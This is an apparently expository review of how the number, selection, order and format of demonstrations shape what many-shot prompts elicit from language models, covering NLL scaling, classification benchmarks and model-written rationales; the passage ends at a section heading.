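# How the choice of demonstrations affects what many-shot prompts elicit from language models

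## How a many-shot prompt is built and how its effect is measured

A many-shot prompt gives a language model dozens to thousands of worked examples and then asks a new question. Each example, usually a question with its answer, is called a demonstration, or shot. Developers use these prompts to raise a model's accuracy on a task, and evaluators use them to test whether a model will take up a behaviour that it does not show when asked without examples.

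The outcome depends on both the number of demonstrations in the prompt and their composition. Composition covers everything about the set except its size, including who wrote the demonstrations, how close their topics are to the final question, how varied they are, their order and the layout of the text. It becomes a practical problem when a test finds nothing, because the cause could be either a poor set of demonstrations or a model that lacks the behaviour.

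### Models and context windows

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, divide training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of web pages, textbooks, academic papers and code. A model with only this training is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They first use instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, with special markers to separate the two. They often follow this with preference tuning, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

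A wrong answer is better evidence of missing knowledge in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. A base model continues a text plausibly, and plausible text contains mistakes. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the error. A base model could continue a bare multiple-choice question in the same way, even if it knew the right answer. An instruction-tuned model has learned that a successful response follows the answer marker, so it is less likely to make this kind of error. Correct demonstrations probably reduce the ambiguity for base models, since another correct answer is the natural continuation after a hundred correct ones.

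Everything in the prompt has to fit into the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory as distinct from training data. Windows have grown quickly. According to Google's *Long context*, earlier models could process 8,000 tokens at a time. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which by Google's estimate is about eight English novels of average length. If each demonstration takes 50 tokens, nearly 20,000 of them would fit. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

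In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, and the effect ends with the prompt. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) uses "many-shot" for prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, compared with a handful in a few-shot prompt.

### Building one prompt

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will adopt the harmless habit of giving everyday temperatures in kelvin. A model asked how warm a bath should be would normally answer in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The evaluator hopes it will answer "311 K" instead.

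The evaluator first builds a demonstration pool larger than the prompt needs, such as 600 questions about temperature with answers in kelvin, and chooses the *source* of its answers. People, the tested model or a stronger model can write them. For behaviours that ordinary assistants refuse, researchers use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Source also covers whether the answers are gold labels (known to be correct), a model's predictions or labels drawn at random.

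Next the evaluator selects 128 of the 600 demonstrations, which involves choosing both their topic match and their diversity. *Topic match* is how close the demonstrations are to the final question, and *diversity* is how much they differ from one another. The two can vary independently. A set of 128 questions about baths and swimming pools matches the final question closely but is not very diverse. A set about bread ovens alone is just as narrow and matches badly, while one that covers weather, cooking, refrigerators and metalwork is diverse even if it never mentions a bath.

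An evaluator can use the same set of demonstrations for every final question or pick a new set for each. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that use a search program to retrieve demonstrations for each new question. Most of these programs look for demonstrations that are similar to the question in wording or meaning. Some also favor diversity, to avoid near-duplicates and to include different approaches to a problem.

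The 128 demonstrations must then be put in order. There are far too many possible orders to test them all, so a careful evaluator draws several at random and reports the spread of results. In the few-shot work that Luo and colleagues review, reordering the same examples moved a model from near-random performance to the best then known on some tasks, and models were more likely to predict answers that appeared near the end of the prompt.

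*Format* is the layout of the text. The evaluator might write "Question: How cold is a refrigerator? Answer: 277 K", with a blank line between demonstrations, or might arrange the same words as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The prompt may begin with an instruction. Each demonstration may also include a rationale, the written reasoning between question and answer. In this example, the rationale would be the conversion from 4 degrees Celsius to 277 K.

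The prompt ends with the final question, in the same format as the demonstrations but with the answer left blank. Luo and colleagues write the whole prompt as q₁a₁ … qₙaₙq\*, where each q is a question, each a is its answer and q\* is the final question. Google's documentation recommends putting the question at the end because models generally perform better on long prompts that way. The evaluator has to keep the final question out of the demonstration pool, or the model could copy the answer.

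### Two measures of the effect

Elicitation strength is how far a prompt raises the rate or the probability of the behaviour, and the two call for different measurements.

The rate at which a prompt elicits a behaviour is the share of sampled answers that show it. The evaluator runs the prompt many times, usually varying the final question, and a person or a classifier marks each answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the same quantity for a single query as its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. An average over queries can hide a few that elicit the behaviour often, so the paper also studies the upper end of the distribution. The 99th percentile, for instance, is a rough estimate of the elicitation probability of the worst of 100 queries.

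Rates are easy to understand but poor at detecting rare events. If the true rate is 3%, 100 independent samples have about a 5% chance of containing no example, and if it is 0.1%, that chance is about 90%. Decoding settings can make detection even harder. An evaluator who always takes the model's most likely token will never see an answer with a probability of 40% if another has 60%.

The second measure avoids sampling. The evaluator fixes an answer in advance, here "311 K", and computes how probable the model makes it after the given prompt. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that probability:

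NLL = −log P(stated answer | demonstrations, final question)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a more likely answer. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the NLL of an answer is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens. If the model gives "311" a probability of 0.02 and then gives "K" a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.01. Using natural logarithms, its NLL is 3.912 + 0.693 = 4.605 nats. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the NLL as a code length, the amount of information needed to write down the answer using the model's predictions as the code. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to 6.6 bits.

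NLL can reveal changes in probability that are too small to show up in a sampled rate. If extra demonstrations raise the probability of "311 K" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 100 samples would almost certainly give a rate of 0% both times. The NLL falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which shows that the prompt is having an effect. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses the related problem of estimating how often, across randomly drawn inputs, a given token becomes a model's top choice. It studies frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. Even methods that search for triggering inputs often return an estimate of exactly zero for events that do occur.

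NLL also has limits. Calculating it requires token probabilities, which some developers do not give to outside testers. It also scores only one wording of an answer. If that wording is "311 K", a model that answers "about 311 kelvin" has adopted the habit, but the probability of its answer does not count toward the score. Long answers accumulate more NLL than short ones, so a fair comparison between two compositions uses the same final questions and stated answers for both.

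### How NLL falls as demonstrations are added

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that the average NLL over many final questions follows a power law:

mean NLL = C n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and K is the level that the mean NLL approaches as n grows. At n = 1 the mean NLL is C + K, so the scale factor C sets how far above K the curve starts. The exponent a sets how fast the curve falls. The formula is undefined at n = 0, so the prompt without demonstrations needs a separate measurement. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −a on a log-log plot, and changing C moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

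A seemingly small difference in C can greatly increase the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given mean NLL. For example, if two compositions both have K = 0 and a = 0.5, the mean NLL for each is C divided by the square root of n. Composition A has C = 8 and composition B has C = 16. The percentages give the probability of the stated answer, assuming it is the same for every final question.

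| Demonstrations | NLL, A | Probability, A | NLL, B | Probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |

Composition A reaches an NLL of 2 with 16 demonstrations and B needs 64. The factor of four holds in every row. In general, setting the two curves equal gives

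n_B / n_A = (C_B / C_A)^(1/a)

so that doubling C multiplies the required number by 2^(1/a). With a = 0.5 that is 4. With a slower curve, a = 0.25, it is 16.

The formula assumes that both compositions share the same a and K. If the exponents differ, the ranking can reverse. A composition with C = 16 and a = 0.75 does worse than A at 4 demonstrations (5.7 against 4), matches it at 16 and does better at 256 (0.25 against 0.5). An evaluator who compared them only on short prompts would choose the wrong one for long prompts. If K differs, the composition with the higher K cannot reach some targets that the other can, because no number of demonstrations takes the mean NLL below K.

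The power law describes measured curves, and other formulas fit them about as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared it with three alternatives, one of them derived from Bayes' theorem, on small models they had trained on synthetic data. Fitted to whole curves, all four had normalised errors of about 0.027. When the researchers fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the errors ranged from 0.049 to 0.114, with 0.062 for the power law. A formula that fits a whole curve well can therefore be less accurate when used to predict results for long prompts from short ones.

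### Why mean NLL does not give a success rate

The percentages in the table assume that the model gives the stated answer the same probability on every question, which is rarely true in real tests. Suppose the model gives the stated answer a probability of 0.5 on one final question and 0.0001 on another. The mean NLL is 4.95 and the average probability is 25%. If the probability were 0.007 on both questions, the mean NLL would be nearly the same, but the average probability would be only 0.7%. The two measures differ because averaging logarithms gives heavy weight to the questions where the stated answer has the lowest probability, while a rate weights every question equally.

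Multiple-choice tests add a further obstacle, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, the model is scored right when the most probable wrong option has 0.1 and wrong when it has 0.3, but the correct answer's NLL is the same in both cases. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this effect through five model families and twelve benchmarks. They studied the computing power spent on training, but the same arithmetic applies to demonstrations. On a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 across the available options, that share fell to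 40%, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Even when a behaviour's rate and its log-probability move in the same direction, their curves differ in shape. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that fit a particular personality. The probability of a matching answer rose slowly at first, then steeply around 50%, and then levelled off. This S-shaped curve is compatible with a power law in log-probability. Reporting only rates can therefore make a behaviour seem to appear suddenly at some number of demonstrations, when its log-probability had been rising all along.

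### What a null result can mean

A null result is a test in which the behaviour did not appear, or appeared no more often than it did without demonstrations. Identifying the second case requires a baseline measured without demonstrations, and adding them does not always improve on it. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tests five base models on school mathematics and medical calculation, with and without a few worked examples, and counts a question as solved when at least one of twenty sampled answers is correct. With the examples, scores rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five. On the medical questions, Qwen3-8B rose from 52% to 72%, while Llama-3B fell from 62% to 46%.

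A null result can mean that the model lacks the behaviour, so that no composition would bring it out, or that the prompt was too weak. The table above shows how easily a weak prompt can be mistaken for a missing behaviour. A test of 100 samples has about a 97% chance of missing the behaviour with 4 demonstrations of composition B, but is practically certain to find it in the same model with 16 demonstrations of composition A.

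Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical in a model's performance without examples, so observed behaviour alone may not show whether a weak prompt caused a failure. Experience suggests taking that explanation seriously. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites findings that models which fail without examples or tools often succeed under better conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says better elicitation could improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, though its methods include tools and groups of cooperating models as well as prompts.

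Asking a model directly for a kind of content can sometimes elicit it when an indirect test does not. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) tested whether models would give solutions that break ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones, in storytelling and problem-solving tasks. When the prompt explicitly asked for such content, three models produced it in 80–87% of cases. The paper presents these figures as descriptive tallies, without a fixed sample size or preset criteria, so they show that the models could produce the content but are weak evidence of how often they would.

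A falling NLL is some evidence for the weak-prompt reading, because it shows that the demonstrations are making the stated answer more likely. But it can also fall because the model is learning the answer format. In the kelvin example, the first few demonstrations teach the model to reply with a bare number and a unit, which makes "311 K" more likely whether or not the model can work out the right temperature. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar early effect in fine-tuning, where learning the answer format produces a quick gain that is separate from learning the capability. A sensible check is to track a wrong answer in the same format, such as "911 K". If both answers become more likely at the same pace, the model may have learned only the format.

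The kelvin habit is an example of elicitation, because the model already knows how to convert temperatures and the demonstrations only indicate which unit to use. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviours more likely from training that widens the set of behaviours a model can reach. The same distinction applies to prompts. Google reports a prompt that widened what its Gemini model could do. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of sentences in the prompt. This result shows that the model could learn the language from those materials, but not whether it already knew any Kalamang. If it had failed with ten sentence pairs, that would have shown only that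 ten were too few to teach it.

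## Classification with up to thousands of demonstrations: selection and order

Labelling tasks are the simplest way to test composition, because every input has one correct label from a fixed list, so a program can score the answers. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to 2,000 demonstrations from five such datasets. In TREC, the model sorts questions into six types, such as those asking for a location or a person. In Banking-77, it matches customers' messages to one of 77 intents, such as "card not working", and in Clinic-150 it chooses among 151 intents from many domains. The other two datasets, TREC-fine and NLU, have 50 and 68 labels.

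The study covered three versions of Llama-2-7B, with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, along with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers shuffled each training set ten times, took the first n examples of each shuffle as demonstrations and averaged the accuracy on 250 test questions. They restricted the models' output to valid labels. Without this constraint, the Llama-2 models scored lower, mostly on the datasets with many labels, but the trends were similar. An evaluator who only receives a model's text output usually can't impose this constraint, so some of the failures they count will come from invented labels.

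### More demonstrations, up to a point

Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by as much as 50.8 percentage points. The Llama-2 with the 80,000-token window gained an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets.

Part of this gain probably comes from showing the model labels that a short prompt leaves out. If a dataset has L equally common labels, the chance that a particular label is missing from n random demonstrations is about

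(1 − 1/L)ⁿ

If demonstrations are drawn at random from 77 equally common labels, the chance that a given label is missing is 88% with 10 demonstrations, 27% with 100 and 0.15% with 500. The measured accuracy curves roughly fit this pattern. A Llama-2 model needed 75 demonstrations to reach 95% of its best accuracy on TREC, which has six labels, and 1,000 on Clinic-150. But label coverage is only part of the explanation. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half of the labels, models generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach the 95% mark on Banking-77 and Clinic-150, but still more than half as many as before. On datasets with fewer labels, they sometimes needed more.

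The researchers also briefly tested two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy levelled off early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling, so the models were still learning from the extra demonstrations which labels were allowed.

Other models got worse as the prompt grew. In *LongICLBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models one to five demonstrations per label. On Banking-77, a Llama-2 model with a 32,000-token window rose from 30.2% to 77.2% and GPT-4-turbo rose from 73.5% to 84.4%, but Claude 3 Opus fell from 60.0% to 26.0%. On Discovery, a harder dataset where the model chooses which of 174 words and phrases links two sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 14.0% to 2.8%, and every other model stayed below 3%. A fine-tuned BERT, a much older model, reached 87% on the same task. Testing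 only the longest Banking-77 prompt would have given Claude 3 Opus less than half of its best score, so a test needs several prompt lengths even when more demonstrations usually help.

### Choosing similar demonstrations

In short prompts, it helps to retrieve demonstrations that resemble the final question. Bertsch and colleagues retrieved them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share. On Banking-77, retrieval beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. The table compares the two methods when the context window of each Llama-2 version was filled.

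| Dataset | Demonstrations | Random | Retrieved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 100 | 56.4% | 92.4% | 36.0 |
| Banking-77 | 838 | 82.4% | 94.3% | 11.9 |
| Banking-77 | 1,750 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 5.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 145 | 60.9% | 87.6% | 26.7 |
| Clinic-150 | 1,169 | 84.4% | 89.8% | 5.4 |
| Clinic-150 | 2,000 | 89.3% | 93.8% | 4.4 |

Part of this convergence occurs because BM25 fills the remaining places at random once it runs out of demonstrations that share a word with the question. BM25 and a second retriever, which uses a language model's representations of the text, also gave different results in short prompts but nearly identical ones in long prompts.

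Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) found even smaller benefits on stronger models in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. Their main comparison used 64 demonstrations and tested random choice against four deliberate methods: choosing by similarity to the question, for diversity or for difficulty, and arranging the demonstrations from easy to hard. The deliberate methods were significantly better than random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons. At the 95% threshold they used, some of those would occur by chance.

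Selection helped more often in classification than across all tasks, though still unreliably. Of the 18 improvements, 13 came from the 60 classification comparisons. Selecting for diversity beat random choice in 6 of its 15 classification tests.

Baek and colleagues attribute the larger retrieval gains in the Llama-2 study to its smaller context windows. Window size is probably not the only reason, because even the smallest window could have held 64 demonstrations from any of the five datasets. The strength of the model probably matters too. On Banking-77, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.8% with random demonstrations, and the best selection method raised that only to 88.6%.

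The same researchers argue that developers should worry less about selecting demonstrations and more about collecting enough of them. To test this, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 synthetic demonstrations per task, kept the better-rated half and added it to the real ones. Across 15 datasets, the model averaged 57.4% with random real demonstrations, 58.6% with the best selection method for each dataset and 60.1% with the enlarged set. On classification, it scored 53.9% with real demonstrations alone, 53.1% with synthetic ones alone and 56.0% with both.

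At peak performance, the enlarged sets took up less than 3% of the context window, so "filling the context window" is a misleading name for this strategy. When the researchers repeated demonstrations to lengthen the prompt further, accuracy generally began to fall once the prompt used more than a quarter of the window.

Retrieval also takes more computation, because each question gets its own demonstrations and the model has to process the whole prompt again every time. If every question gets the same demonstrations, the developer can process them once and store the result, which is called caching. To combine the two approaches, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, retrieved 20 similar demonstrations for each question and added a set shared by all questions, for a total of 50 to 200. They chose the shared set either at random or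 by grouping the test questions into clusters by meaning and picking demonstrations close to the centre of each cluster.

On Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both mixtures matched or beat the best single method, at about a tenth of the cost of full retrieval with 200 demonstrations. On TREC-fine, full retrieval gained almost nothing beyond 50 demonstrations, while random selection was still improving between 150 and 200. This fits the idea that the first few similar demonstrations account for most of the gain and later ones are barely more relevant than randomly chosen ones.

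On MetaTool, a dataset about when and how to use software tools, both models scored almost the same with full retrieval as with no demonstrations. Random demonstrations raised the score, and the mixture raised it further. An evaluator who selected demonstrations by similarity alone would therefore have found almost no effect, even though both models respond to demonstrations on this task. Adding a random set to the comparison guards against this mistake and takes little extra work.

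### Fixed sets that do better or worse than a random draw

A random set is convenient, but a better fixed set may exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, looked for one by treating the demonstrations as if they were training data. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would push a model's adjustable numbers. The researchers trained a short block of such numbers, placed in front of the prompt of a small model, and recorded the gradient of every training example at several points along the way. They then searched for the n demonstrations whose average gradient came closest to the average over the whole training set:

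minimise ‖ G(all examples) − G(chosen examples) ‖

There are too many possible subsets to check, so the search adds one demonstration at a time and then tries up to 32 swaps. The same chosen set is used for every question, and it also works with larger models than the one used to select it.

With 128 demonstrations, this raised Llama 3 70B's average over nine datasets from 54.0% to 58.9%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 53.2% to 58.1%. On five commercial models the gain was between 1 and 2.5 points. But about 60% of Llama's gain came from two datasets, and on two others the chosen set did slightly worse than a random one.

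The largest effect was on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's scores on the four datasets that the researchers also tested with 1,024 demonstrations. HellaSwag has multiple-choice questions, and in Break and SMCalFlow the model translates sentences into a structured form.

| Dataset | Random, 128 | Chosen, 128 | Random, 1,024 | Chosen, 1,024 |
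|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 61.6% | 77.3% | 55.1% | 58.9% |
| HellaSwag | 86.6% | 87.7% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| Break | 36.7% | 37.1% | 42.1% | 42.2% |
| SMCalFlow | 38.2% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 52.8% |

The advantage of selection shrank on three of the four datasets, most on MNLI, where it fell from 15.7 points to 3.9. But on MNLI both selected and random sets also did worse with 1,024 demonstrations than with 128. The best result came from a small, well-chosen set, and no random set matched it, whatever its size. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) reports a similar pattern in much shorter prompts. In its tests of five small instruction-tuned models on MNLI and two related datasets, a few representative examples often matched or beat a larger number.

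Label balance may explain some of the benefit, because the sets chosen by gradient matching had a mix of labels much closer to that of the test questions than random sets did. Selection can also do serious harm. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed set of "typical" demonstrations, the ones BM25 retrieved most often for other training examples, and Llama 3 70B's average fell to 39.8%, 14 points below its average with random demonstrations. On MTOP, which involves turning spoken-style requests into commands, it scored 8.4%, compared with 44.7% with random demonstrations.

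Selecting for diversity is the other common alternative to similarity. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, built sets one demonstration at a time, each time adding the candidate with the highest value of

α × (similarity to the question) + (1 − α) × (difference from those already chosen)

With α = 1 this is ordinary similarity retrieval, and lower values give more weight to variety. Pure similarity worked best for classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.1% with four similar demonstrations, 92.8% with the equal mixture and 91.3% with random ones. On a task that involved writing database queries, the mixture scored 71.1%, compared with 62.8% for pure similarity and 12.5% for random selection.

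Variety also tended to help when the demonstrations came from a different source than the questions, although the differences in classification were small. When Gemma-2-9B labelled movie reviews after seeing four shopping reviews, a method that favoured variety scored 90.5%, and one that selected only for similarity scored 89.4%. The main tests used only four or eight demonstrations. A random set of several hundred is already varied, so we can infer little from these results about whether deliberate diversity would help in a many-shot prompt.

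### Random order and sorted order

Order also matters less in long prompts, provided it is random. Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the same demonstrations and counted how many of the model's answers changed. On every dataset, less than half as many answers changed with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. Counting changed answers is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two orders can produce the same number of correct answers on different questions.

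Placing the most similar demonstrations first or last made little difference either. Baek and colleagues measured average classification scores of 53.4% with the most similar demonstrations first, 53.9% with them last and 53.9% in random order. For text classification and linear regression, *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a standard deviation across random orders of about 11% of the mean loss. When demonstrations contain written reasoning, however, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that sensitivity to order grows with the number of demonstrations.

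Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping demonstrations by label reduced accuracy more as prompts grew longer. With 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama-2 fell by 25.7 points, from about 84% in random order to roughly 59% when sorted. That is slightly below the original Llama-2's accuracy with 145 demonstrations in random order. Sorting had little effect in short prompts because most labels appeared only once or not at all.

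Li and colleagues found the same problem in commercial models, using far fewer demonstrations. They tested models on TacRED, where the task is to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, and gave three demonstrations for each of 41 relations. Grouping these 123 demonstrations by relation lowered GPT-4-turbo's performance by 20.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 22.3%, but ChatGLM3-6B's by only 3.3%.

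A label's position in the prompt explains some of these losses. After grouping, Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B did well only on labels near the end of the prompt. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse regardless of where a label appeared, which suggests a second cause.

### Looking up relevant demonstrations

Bertsch and colleagues propose that a model with a long prompt mainly looks up demonstrations relevant to the final question, rather than combining all of them into a general rule for separating the labels. On this account, a longer prompt helps because it is more likely to contain useful demonstrations. This would also explain why retrieval loses its advantage, since the model does its own retrieval inside the prompt.

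They tested the idea by restricting attention, which lets a language model use earlier tokens while processing a later one. Normally, the model can use all the earlier demonstrations when it processes each new one. The researchers divided 500 Banking-77 demonstrations into blocks of 50 and removed most of the attention between blocks, but let the model use all 500 when processing the final question. If the model needed to combine information across the whole set, accuracy should have fallen sharply.

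| What each demonstration could draw on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier demonstrations | 80.0% |
| Its own block only | 18.7% |
| Its own block and the one before | 51.2% |
| Its own block and the first block | 62.2% |
| Its own block, the one before and the first | 75.1% |
| Its own block, the two before and the first | 77.5% |

The last arrangement removed nearly all long-range links between demonstrations but kept 97% of the original accuracy. The first block matters because language models tend to direct spare attention to the beginning of a text and work poorly when they can't attend to it.

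A second experiment varied the size of the blocks. With fewer than ten demonstrations per block, accuracy was close to zero and adding blocks made it worse. With larger blocks, adding more of them raised accuracy sharply, even though this gave no demonstration more context. Each demonstration seems to need a few neighbours before the model can use it, and beyond that the number of demonstrations it can look up matters most.

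Bertsch and colleagues suggest that sorting by label hurts performance because the model has to process demonstrations alongside others with different labels, and does this well only over short distances. The 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations include only about eight per label, so in a sorted prompt most of a demonstration's nearest neighbours share its label. Lookup alone would not explain the harm, since order should then hardly matter. The experiments are consistent with Bertsch and colleagues' explanation but do not test it directly.

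*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives more direct evidence of lookup, on a much smaller scale. Gao and Gao studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B, in prompts with up to 12 demonstrations and two labels, often made-up words such as "foo" and "bar". They traced how the model reaches its answer by copying internal activity from one prompt into another. At each label, the model stores the label together with the class of the sentence before it. At the final question, about 90 attention heads (small components that move information between positions) find the stored classes that match the question and copy their labels.

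The model's answer depended on the class of a demonstration and hardly at all on its exact words. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the log-probability gap between the two labels by 0.08 nats. Replacing it with one of the opposite class, while keeping the label, changed the gap by 2.87 nats, which cuts the odds of the correct label about eighteenfold. The researchers also found about two dozen heads that counteract bias toward the most recent label. Disabling them left the model biased toward the last label, so these heads help explain why random orders give similar results.

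Gao and Gao found that the lookup was weak unless at least one label had appeared twice. This is consistent with Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on LongICLBench, where its accuracy on Banking-77 rose from 28.8% with one demonstration per label to 79.4% with two, although nobody has shown that the same mechanism is responsible. They also found that each head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching demonstrations. Each extra match would therefore add less, which may be one reason accuracy levels off.

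### Ordering the demonstrations in an elicitation test

For labelling tasks, a random order is a fair default, and scores should vary only modestly across random orders once the prompt holds hundreds of demonstrations. Many data files list their examples class by class, so an evaluator can easily use a sorted order by accident. Sorted order is a poor default, and a low score from such a prompt is weak evidence about the model until the evaluator has shuffled the demonstrations and rerun the test.

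This advice applies to tests in which the demonstrations have several different answers. If every demonstration shows the same behaviour, as in the kelvin example, there are no labels to group, so the sorting results do not apply directly.

The size of the penalty on current models is also uncertain. The label-sorting experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, while Gao and Gao (2026) and Dikaios and colleagues (2026) used small open models with short prompts. None of these studies tested a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2. An evaluator can measure the penalty on a newer model by running the same demonstrations twice, once shuffled and once sorted by label.

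## Model-written reasoning and the weight of a few examples

A labelled dataset is enough to build demonstrations for a classification task. For multi-step problems, researchers often want each demonstration to include a rationale, but many datasets give only the final answer. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proposed having the tested model write the rationales itself, and called this reinforced in-context learning. In *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the method on five models and asked which of the resulting demonstrations raise accuracy.

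The method starts with questions whose correct final answers are known. The model answers each one without demonstrations, writing out its reasoning. A program then discards every response with a wrong final answer, and the remaining questions, rationales and answers become the demonstrations in the prompt.

Wan and colleagues compared this with three prompts built without the filter. They used 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, with 75 labelled questions per task for building demonstrations and usually 100 others for testing. The table shows average accuracy.

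| Demonstrations in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 questions and answers, no rationales | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| All 75, with self-written rationales, right or wrong | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| All 75, with rationales written after seeing the answer | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Only those with a correct self-written answer | 79.6% | 80.3% |

On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter kept an average of 51 of the 75 demonstrations, and dropping the rest raised accuracy by 5.5 points.

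### Ranking demonstrations by influence

The filter treats all correct responses as equally useful. To test whether they are, Wan and colleagues studied Gemini 1.5 Pro on three of the tasks. In geometric shapes, the model names the figure that a string of drawing commands would produce. In disambiguation, it decides what a pronoun refers to. In logical deduction, it works out the order of seven objects from clues. The pools held 43, 42 and 46 demonstrations.

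A pool of 43 demonstrations has about 8.8 trillion subsets, far too many to test, so the researchers tested a random sample. They wrote each subset as a row of ones and zeros. With a pool of four, for example, (1, 0, 1, 0) would be a prompt with the first and third demonstrations. For each sampled subset e, they measured g(e), its accuracy on a set of validation questions. They fitted a Gaussian process to these results, a statistical model that predicts the accuracy of an untested subset from the tested ones and relies most on those with similar contents.

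The fitted function ĝ is smooth, so it has a slope in the direction of each demonstration. A positive slope means that adding the demonstration should raise accuracy. The influence score of demonstration j is its average slope over the T tested subsets:

influence(j) = (1/T) Σₜ ∂ĝ/∂eⱼ, evaluated at each tested subset eₜ

Finally, the researchers sorted the pool by this score and built prompts of increasing size from the top of the ranking and from the bottom.

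On geometric shapes, about ten top-ranked demonstrations matched or beat the bottom thirty. On disambiguation, fewer than twenty top-ranked demonstrations came close to the accuracy of all 42, and the rest added a few points at most. On the other two tasks, accuracy peaked early and then fell as lower-ranked demonstrations were added. When the geometric shapes demonstrations were chosen at random, accuracy rose almost steadily with their number, so someone who saw only those results would have concluded that a longer prompt is always better.

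The gap between the top and bottom sets is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used accuracy on the same validation questions to rank the demonstrations and to compare the sets. A demonstration could rank highly just because it suited those questions. Their main experiments, described below, avoid this by measuring accuracy on separate test questions.

### How more demonstrations can help by chance

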